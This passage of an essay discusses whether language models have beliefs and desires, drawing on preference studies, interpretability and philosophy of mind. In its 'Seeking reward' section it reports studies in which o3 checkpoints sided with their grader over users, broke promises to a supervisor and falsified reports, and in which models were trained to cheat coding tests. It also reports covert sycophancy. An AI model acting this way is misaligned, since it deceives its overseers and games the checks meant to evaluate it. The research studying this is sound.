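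A commenter on the post describes a simple system that has something like a goal without any utilities. A decision transformer learns to predict records of behaviour, such as games played by many people. To make it play well, a programmer specifies that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. This works fairly well, but the predicted move is not always the one most likely to win. Suppose players in the records chose a cautious move in 90 per cent of games and won half of them, and chose a bold move in the other 10 per cent and won 80 per cent of them. Cautious wins then make up 45 per cent of all games and bold wins 8 per cent. When the programmer specifies a win, the system therefore plays the cautious move 85 per cent of the time, although the bold move is more likely to win.

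The system predicts what winners did, whereas a player who wanted to win would look for moves that lead to a win. If the programmer asked for a losing player, the system would play to lose. Any desire it has depends on the prompt and lasts only as long as the prompt does.

### Writing about wanting, playing a character and having a tendency

A language model can write "I want to see the sea" because those words often follow the ones before them. It can also play a sailor who wants to see the sea, and keep the sailor's plans and complaints consistent throughout the story. It can do both without having a stable tendency to bring anything about. To show such a tendency, it would have to pursue the same result in different situations and change its methods when they stopped working.

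Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants coffee and believes that the café is open will walk there, even if it has closed. The definition makes desires testable, because the same person should go somewhere else for coffee if they are led to believe that the café is closed.

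A language model on its own can act only by writing. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out desires, since people also do a great deal in writing, and someone who lived entirely through text could still want things. They find some evidence of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder. That might be strategy, but a good predictor of text would also take account of earlier rounds.

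The characters a model plays complicate the search for its own desires, as they did the search for its beliefs. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. A probe trained on the usual helpful assistant also predicted the choices of very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences were mostly the reverse of the assistant's. In one of their two models, changing the activations along the probe's direction changed which task the model chose. The model apparently uses some of the same machinery to represent different characters' preferences. This is more than writing about wanting, but the preferences still change with the character.

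### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

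P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives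 for one Japanese life.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also found near-perfect transitivity when models chose between investments. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences was not. Consistency is still weak evidence of desire, because a film critic could rank 500 films consistently without wanting to see any of them again.

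Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes that models prefer motivate them to do anything. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

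| Comparison | How often judges preferred the entry named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a great effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their work, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Telling them to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choice experiments do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate people.

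A defender of machine desires could answer that the models didn't believe the promise. On Stalnaker's definition, a model that wants to save lives has no reason to write a better essay unless it believes the essay will save them. The harmful outcomes did make the work worse in the same kind of prompt, which is some evidence against this reply. But training to refuse harmful requests might lower quality whether or not a model believes the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models of the time.

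Another test has models act on their choices rather than just promise to. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Given the same two lengths, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing joke meanings for acronyms. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy.

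Nearly every model most preferred the questions that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To create these questions, they let models write whatever they liked, then made up questions that would lead to similar texts, mostly abstract reflections. A model might pick such a question simply because it is already likely to produce the answer, even though the name "leisure" suggests that it enjoys this kind of writing. That would be a preference in the thin sense that active inference allows, in which the preferred outcome is the one with the highest prior probability. The experiment does not show that the models would overcome an obstacle to reach that outcome.

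Some of the apparent consistency may also come from answering habits, since several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues excluded these models, the link between capability and consistency became too weak to distinguish from chance on professional tasks, but remained on everyday questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences fitted to a model's answers can mispredict what it does in economic games. The comparison used only the final round of each game, so later moves could not explain the difference. The largest consistent error concerned the model's own payoff.

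These results fit together if models have stable tendencies to choose certain kinds of tasks but don't generally work towards the distant outcomes they rank highly. A tendency to avoid alphabetising is closer to a desire than a ranking of paintings is, because the tendency affects what the model does next. There would be stronger evidence of a desire if models also took steps to avoid such tasks when nobody offered them a choice.

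### Seeking reward

The closest test of Stalnaker's definition is to change a model's beliefs and observe what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this test to find out whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that wants approval and a model that wants to help its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards.

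They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents, and trained a model to predict them. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy writes in a given style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader likes the style, users don't) − logit R(users like the style, grader doesn't)

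where logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The contrast is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, and follow the grader in order to help them. The documents also never describe how AI systems behave, so the model can't just imitate one that obeys its grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The main exception was the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

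They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

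Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

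| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing, and the late version's were almost 70 times as high. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

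Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by cheating. For one choice of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention the cheats the models had learned, so at least the first model seems to have acquired a general tendency to please graders as well as the specific cheats.

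This is better evidence of desire than consistent choices are. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader, much as someone who wants coffee walks to whichever café they believe is open. But the experiments used one reinforcement learning run and mostly short coding tasks, so they don't show how far the tendency extends. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Their results therefore can't show what the model ultimately wants, if it wants anything.

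### Whether the desires come from generative training

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through generative training, by having them predict the next token in the documents. How much those beliefs affected a model's behaviour depended on how much reinforcement learning it had already had. This suggests that models get their beliefs about the grader from prediction, and that reinforcement learning makes them aim for its approval.

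The division is not complete, however. All four versions of o3 came from within the reinforcement learning run, so nobody knows how the model would have behaved straight after pretraining. The early version already showed some sensitivity to the grader, which might have come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning. The original gpt-oss-120b can't be used to tell which, because it was not purely pretrained either.

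Pretraining also influences what later training rewards. Much of this later training gets its reward from reward models, which predict preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, or closeness to others. The difference persisted even when the researchers used the same preference data and training procedure, and they traced it to the pretrained models. A chatbot could therefore acquire a preference through reinforcement learning that originally came from generative training on text.

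The origin of the preferences in the choice experiments is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have similar utilities because they learned from overlapping pretraining data. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained models to dislike tedious work, because many customers want models to do it, but they had no pretrained models for comparison. Asking pretrained models the same questions may not help. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three pretrained models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9 per cent of questions, whatever the options were. They had not learned to answer in the required format, so their choices don't show whether they had preferences.

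In principle, imitation of human writing and training on reward can both contribute to a single tendency. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, reward only rescales the probabilities that the pretrained model already gave, so it makes a tendency common only if imitation has already made it likely enough to reinforce. Suppose reward multiplies by 150 the odds that the model pleases the grader in a way that harms the user. A pretrained model that does this 1 per cent of the time will do it about 60 per cent of the time after training, but one that does it once in 100,000 times will still do it only about 0.15 per cent of the time.

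## Whether the representations and attitudes are real

The late version of o3 chose its actions as if it wanted its grader's approval. According to the fourth premise, any such desire is a real feature of the model, not just a useful description of it. This raises three questions. Do the representations exist in the system, or only in scientists' explanations of it? Are beliefs and desires anything more than patterns in behaviour? And does the structure that models learn belong to the world, or only to their data and design? These questions can be answered differently. Dispositionalists, for example, hold that a system can have beliefs without having representations.

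### Needing representations and containing them

Critics of representation often claim both that the best explanation of a system does not need to mention representations and that the system does not contain any. The philosopher Anthony Chemero separates these claims. A well-known example is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Chemero grants that the angle of the arms could count as representing the engine's speed. But equations for how the angle and the speed affect each other already explain what the governor does, and calling the angle a representation adds no predictions.

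An explanation can also need something that the system doesn't contain. For example, engineers treat water as continuous when they calculate its flow, although it consists of molecules.

Othello-GPT's weights also provide equations, which in principle determine every prediction it makes. Nobody could tell from millions of multiplications what the network would predict if one disc changed colour, but someone who knows which activations encode the disc can tell at once. Mentioning representations therefore helps to explain Othello-GPT in a way that it does not help to explain the governor, though this does not settle whether the network contains any representations.

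### Three readings of an edited activation

A realist says that it does. On this view, an activation stands for a disc and the researchers' edit makes it false.

A fictionalist accepts the same measurements but thinks it is literally false, though useful, to say that the activation represents a disc. Researchers can use the story about discs to decide which numbers to change and to predict what will happen. The philosopher Mark Sprevak set out this position for neuroscience and raised two objections to it. Treating something as a fiction seems to require a mind that can represent it, so a fictionalist about the brain still has to explain representation. A false story also doesn't seem to explain why the brain succeeds at anything. The first objection has little force against fictionalism about artificial networks alone, because the researchers can do the pretending. The second is harder to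 avoid, because if nothing in Othello-GPT stands for a disc, the fictionalist needs another explanation of why the story correctly predicts the effects of edits, even for boards that no legal game can reach.

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between these two. She holds that a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it calculates, and that researchers add a gloss about what the mechanism's states represent. In one of her examples, a theory of early vision, certain cells detect sharp changes in brightness. In our surroundings, these changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so we say that the cells represent edges. In different surroundings, the same calculation might pick out something else, or nothing useful.

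Similarly, suppose a factory scheduled its jobs by rules that exactly matched those of Othello. Othello-GPT, with the same weights, could then predict the next job, and we would say that the edited activation represents a machine and not a disc. On Egan's view, the edit shows that the network really calculates an intermediate result on which its output depends, but we describe that result as representing discs only because we are interested in Othello.

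A realist who ties content to history can reply that the network was trained on Othello games and has never had any connection to a factory. Egan's defenders can answer that this history makes no difference to how the network works now. Further editing can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same results.

Matsutani and colleagues define a world model in a way that avoids the issue. They count a language model as containing one if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its activations and those activations contribute to its predictions. A realist, a fictionalist and Egan could all agree that a network passes this test. But the test is hard to carry out well. Matsutani and colleagues had to erase the map of fruits repeatedly and retrain the probe each time, because a network may restore information from whatever remains. They also compared the effect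 only with the effect of erasing random directions, so erasing other task-relevant information might have done as much damage.

### Whose model it is in active inference

Researchers in active inference disagree about whether the organism has a generative model at all, or whether the model belongs to the scientists who describe it. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) divide the theory's mathematics into the generative model, which gives the joint probability of causes and observations, and the recognition density, which is the organism's current best guess about the causes.

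For example, an animal sees a striped shape that is either a tiger or a toy. Tigers make up nine in ten such shapes. The shape is silent, as a tiger would be 20 per cent of the time and a toy 90 per cent of the time. The joint probabilities are therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a silent tiger and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a silent toy. If q is the probability that the animal gives to a tiger, its free energy, the quantity that the theory says organisms reduce, is

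F = q ln(q / 0.18) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.09)

The animal starts at q = 0.9, where F is about 1.46. F is lowest, at 1.31, when q is 0.67, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule (0.18/0.27). An animal that keeps changing q to lower F therefore ends up with the correct probability.

Ramstead and colleagues say that the animal's internal states encode q, but that no physical state encodes the generative model, which supplies 0.18 and 0.09. They say the organism "entails" the model, meaning that the model is implicit in how the organism's internal states and actions change. They conclude, contrary to Gładziejewski, that generative models are not structural representations, although the states that encode the best guess may resemble the world in the way he requires. This puts the map in temporary states, like the board in Othello-GPT's activations.

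If no part of the animal encodes the model, perhaps only the scientist has one. Ramstead and colleagues write that any system which avoids surprising states will look as if it is minimising free energy. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also looks as if it is minimising something, but nobody thinks the ball has a model of the bowl. Ramstead and colleagues reply that the generative model still has causal effects, because it determines the direction in which q changes. But something physical in the animal, such as the strength of connections between its nerve cells, must make q change in that direction. Those connections would then be a natural place to look for the model, and the organism would have it after all.

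In *Representation Wars*, Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) propose a compromise in which a brain that works by active inference will generally contain both representational and non-representational processes. They count a process as representational if it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. To plan, for instance, the brain has to consult its estimates of hidden states, which meet both conditions. However, they assume that active inference is a suitable theory and that the graph of the model maps onto the brain's anatomy. Anyone who thinks the graph is part of the scientist's description, and not of the brain, rejects the second assumption.

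The dispute is easier to resolve for machines. If a programmer writes an active-inference agent and stores the figures 0.9 and 0.2 in its memory, the machine has the model in an ordinary sense. A language model is a mixed case because it calculates each next-token probability, but its distribution over all possible texts is only implicit in the weights and the program that uses them.

### Dennett's real patterns

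Beliefs and desires could be real even if no single internal state corresponds to each of them. Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, allows this because it requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explains its behaviour well. Dennett's version relies on the intentional stance, in which we work out what a rational agent in the system's position would believe and want, then predict that the system will act accordingly.

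Dennett denied that this makes beliefs mere inventions. He argued that the patterns interpreters use are real, and that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. Suppose a row of 1,000 lamps alternates between ten on and ten off, except for ten faulty lamps. Listing the state of every lamp takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the positions of the faulty lamps takes little more than 100, since ten bits are enough to pick out one lamp in 1,000. The pattern is therefore real despite its exceptions. If half the lamps, chosen at random, broke the rule, using the rule would save no bits.

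"This assistant believes that the Earth is round" similarly summarises many thousands of possible conversations, with exceptions for role-play. Two interpreters might prefer summaries with different exceptions, and Dennett allowed that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. On this view, beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity, which people can't find by taking an object apart but can use to predict when it will tip over.

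The standard may be too generous. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Late in life, Dennett himself called systems based on language models "counterfeit people".

### Schwitzgebel and Posłajko on superficial belief

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends superficialism, a broader family of views that includes interpretationism. On these views, whether something has a belief depends entirely on relatively observable facts about it, and not on its deeper structure. If only behaviour counted, even a block of solid balsa wood would have a belief, provided it always acted exactly as a believer would, though Schwitzgebel adds that such a block is presumably physically impossible. His own version also counts conscious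 experiences and dispositions to draw inferences, but excludes brain states and the fine details of how a mind processes information.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, not in having such a brain. He also argues that a word for belief would be less useful if it applied only to creatures with our internal structure. If one friend believed something and another had all the same reactions because of a different structure, we would need another word for what they share, and we would ordinarily use that word instead.

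Because nobody can tell which machines are conscious, if any are, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for the part of belief that does not involve experience. A language model has a belief* if it states the claim when asked, uses it where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and keeps doing so until it receives contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. This exchange is too old to be good evidence about current models, but it shows how a system can fail the test. Schwitzgebel thought that models at the time already came close enough to meeting these conditions to have beliefs* about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

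He expects robots to make such talk unavoidable. If someone secretly moves a patient's pills and the nursing robot goes to the old drawer, we will naturally say that it believed the pills were there. In time, he suggests, people will drop the asterisk, and the meaning of "belief" will have changed.

Posłajko (2026), in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, agrees that belief attributions can be true but denies that beliefs are a natural kind. Natural kinds support surprising generalisations. Predators, for example, apparently have much in common besides hunting, whereas heads of state have little in common beyond what the title means. Posłajko thinks beliefs are like heads of state, because very little follows from a belief alone. Someone who believes the sea is cold may stay on the beach or dive in to impress their friends.

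Curry replies in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that Posłajko's grounds for accepting that socially constructed beliefs exist also make those beliefs real by his own definition. For Curry, a correct attribution lets people make many successful predictions. Posłajko answers that an attribution can be correct without being a rich source of predictions, as calling someone a head of state usually is. They disagree largely about how much predictive power a category needs to be called real.

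Posłajko requires a believer to have a dense web of dispositions, including plans and motivations of its own. A robot that combined a chatbot with an automatic vacuum cleaner might answer questions, defend its answers and navigate by them, and still not qualify as a believer. By this standard, evidence about desire is also evidence about belief, so if reinforcement learning gives a model a stable aim that it pursues in varied ways, this strengthens the case that it has beliefs. Posłajko adds that people may also ask whether calling machines believers would serve their own social and moral purposes.

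### Quasi-beliefs and thought logging

The philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets us discuss a model's attitudes without settling whether they are genuine. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretivism defines belief in exactly this way, but that Chalmers is giving the meaning of a new word, not a theory of belief. Someone who rejects interpretivism can therefore still say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

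Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes these states to quasi-agents. He identifies a quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the computer running it. This resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might involve a separate agent.

The definition mentions only behaviour, but Chalmers also wants researchers to study a system's internal states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's relevant attitudes to propositions over time. For example, a log might record that at a certain moment the system gave a probability of 0.7 to its being hot outside. A probe for temperature is not enough, since the same information could be part of a belief, a desire or a supposition.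 Researchers would have to identify both the proposition and the attitude, and Chalmers assesses probes, written reasoning and philosophical theories of content as ways to do so.

Cappelen and Dever are more doubtful and argue that studying a language model's mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states. They prefer to start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question.

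### A lookup table with the same behaviour

We can test these views on two systems that behave identically but work differently. One is a neural network trained to predict text. The other is a table that lists every possible text up to some length, along with the probability the network gives each next token. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine in 1981, which held a conversation by looking up stored replies. No one could build the table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of 20 tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if both systems used the same random numbers to choose their tokens, nobody could tell them apart by talking to them.

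The table is also a generative model by the statistical definition, like the table of email counts. The table and the network differ in how they arrive at the probabilities. The network has far too few weights to store each entry separately, so it has to use the same weights for many texts.

| View of belief | What decides whether a system believes | Do the insides matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Behaviour | No |
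| Superficialism including experience | Behaviour and experience | Only through experience |
| Representationalism | Internal states and what they do | Yes |
| Quasi-belief | Behaviour, by stipulation | No |

A representationalist would distinguish the network from the table by editing them. Suppose both give the latitude of Marby as 60 degrees north. If the network uses one direction for latitude, changing Marby's value to 50 could also change the network's answers about the length of the day and the distance to other towns. Changing one entry in the table would change only its prediction after one exact text. The table contains a correct continuation for each question but no state that stands for the latitude.

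Interpretationists have to treat the two systems alike, and so does Posłajko, because he considers only dispositions and the two systems have the same ones. A strict interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs. Others may reply that a physically impossible machine is a poor guide to a concept people developed for dealing with actual systems. In practice, a finite system can respond sensibly to so many situations only if it reuses what it has learned, so behaviour is good evidence of internal organisation even if belief doesn't consist in that organisation. This reply also helps List, who treats successful explanation as evidence of a capacity and could treat the table as a case where that evidence is misleading.

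Cappelen and Dever point out that a common dismissal of language models, "it is just autocomplete", is no better an argument than "a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton". The dismissal also needs the claim that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. The corresponding claim is true of the table, because a single entry completely explains each output. For the network, someone would have to show that its behavior can be fully explained without appealing to what its states represent, and the Othello experiments make that difficult.

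### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A realist about representations can still doubt that they match the structure of the world. In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only shadows of the things behind them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares training data to these shadows and proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces the data.

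To measure how similar two models are, they found each picture's k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the k pictures with the most similar activations, and calculated the proportion that appeared in both lists. If the three nearest neighbours of a picture of a cat are a dog, a fox and a sofa in one model, and a dog, a fox and a tiger in the other, the score for that picture is 2/3. The score for the two models is the average over all pictures. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language model the captions.

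Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than weak ones were. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. With 1,024 pictures and lists of ten neighbours, unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. The best-matched pair shared far more neighbours than chance would give, but most of their neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

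They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, so two large networks are less likely to fit the same data in very different ways.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events. Each network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best similarity between observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

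log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

In the villager's records, the shop is open and the street busy on 40 per cent of days, compared with 25 per cent if the two were independent, so the similarity is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. For an open shop and a quiet street it is ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92. If photographs and sentences each record every event one-to-one, any two events have the same probability of occurring together in both records, so a network trained on the photographs will learn the same similarities as one trained on the sentences.

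The proof shows less about reality than the name "Platonic" suggests. The formula gives the same value if we swap a and b, so these similarities don't show whether the shop draws the crowd or the crowd influences the shopkeeper. Real observations also lose information. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of watching a total eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In support of the hypothesis, they report that models learn roughly the same arrangement of colours from pictures as from text. But they compare this arrangement with human colour perception, in which violet is close to red although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The models may have converged on how people see colours rather than on the physics of light.

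### Shared data and shared architecture

Models could also agree because they have similar data or designs. If every model learned Marby's latitude from copies of the same faulty encyclopedia, they would all agree on 60 degrees. Overlapping data is a less obvious explanation when one model has seen only pictures and the other only text, but it is still possible because people often choose to photograph and write about the same things.

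*Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, measured how similar the models' representations were to each other, both after training and with random weights. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. The untrained networks scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. The study concludes that the models' shared architecture produces much of the similarity and that training makes them less alike. On this account, the similarity that remains after training comes from the shared architecture and the statistics of language, and is not evidence of a common model of reality.

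*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. Three models that process text from left to right resembled one another more, as measured by CKA, than any of them resembled a model that processes text in both directions, regardless of which organisation had trained them. The result is inconclusive because the neighbour measure did not separate the two groups, and because models with different architectures also tend to have different training tasks.

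### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models' representations have nothing in common. If each model has thousands of activations and the test has only about a thousand pictures, even random numbers will show many accidental correlations. CKA, one of these measures, adds them up, so wider models get higher scores. Deeper models also get higher scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best accidental score rises with the number of pairs compared.

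To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and recalculated the best score each time. This gave a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced each original score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s was below the threshold. A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, for example, while a perfect score stays at 1.

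They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. However, the distances between even nearby items differed from model to model. For example, a cat's nearest neighbours might be a dog and a fox in two models, but the dog might be much closer than the fox in one and about equally close in the other.

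Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on which things are neighbours but not on a common overall geometry. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a common geometry would also imply common neighbours. Their result also weakens the CKA-based comparison with untrained networks in *Convergence Without Understanding*. If that paper did not correct for the size of the models, some of the similarity it found between random networks could be due to chance.

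Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *From Plato to Aristotle*, which ranks criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic claim requires agreement by a criterion at the strong end of this ranking, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, a criterion near the weak end.

Neither kind of agreement by itself determines what the models' states are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a stronger account of what fixes the content of these states, proponents of the hypothesis risk mistaking accidental correlation for representation. The agreement is still better evidence than the structural similarities that Newman showed are easy to find, because it concerns how separately trained networks group the same items. But we can't tell from it whether the networks group towns by latitude or by what people write about northern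 places.

The convergence includes discriminative models as well as generative ones. The 78 vision models included classifiers trained on labels, and Gröger and colleagues also tested a family of classifiers. The networks in Huh and colleagues' proof are discriminative too, since they learn to tell real pairs from random ones. But training on narrow labels may reduce the agreement. CLIP was more similar to language models than other vision models were, and became less similar after further training to classify images. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that a network with fewer tasks has more freedom in how it represents its inputs.
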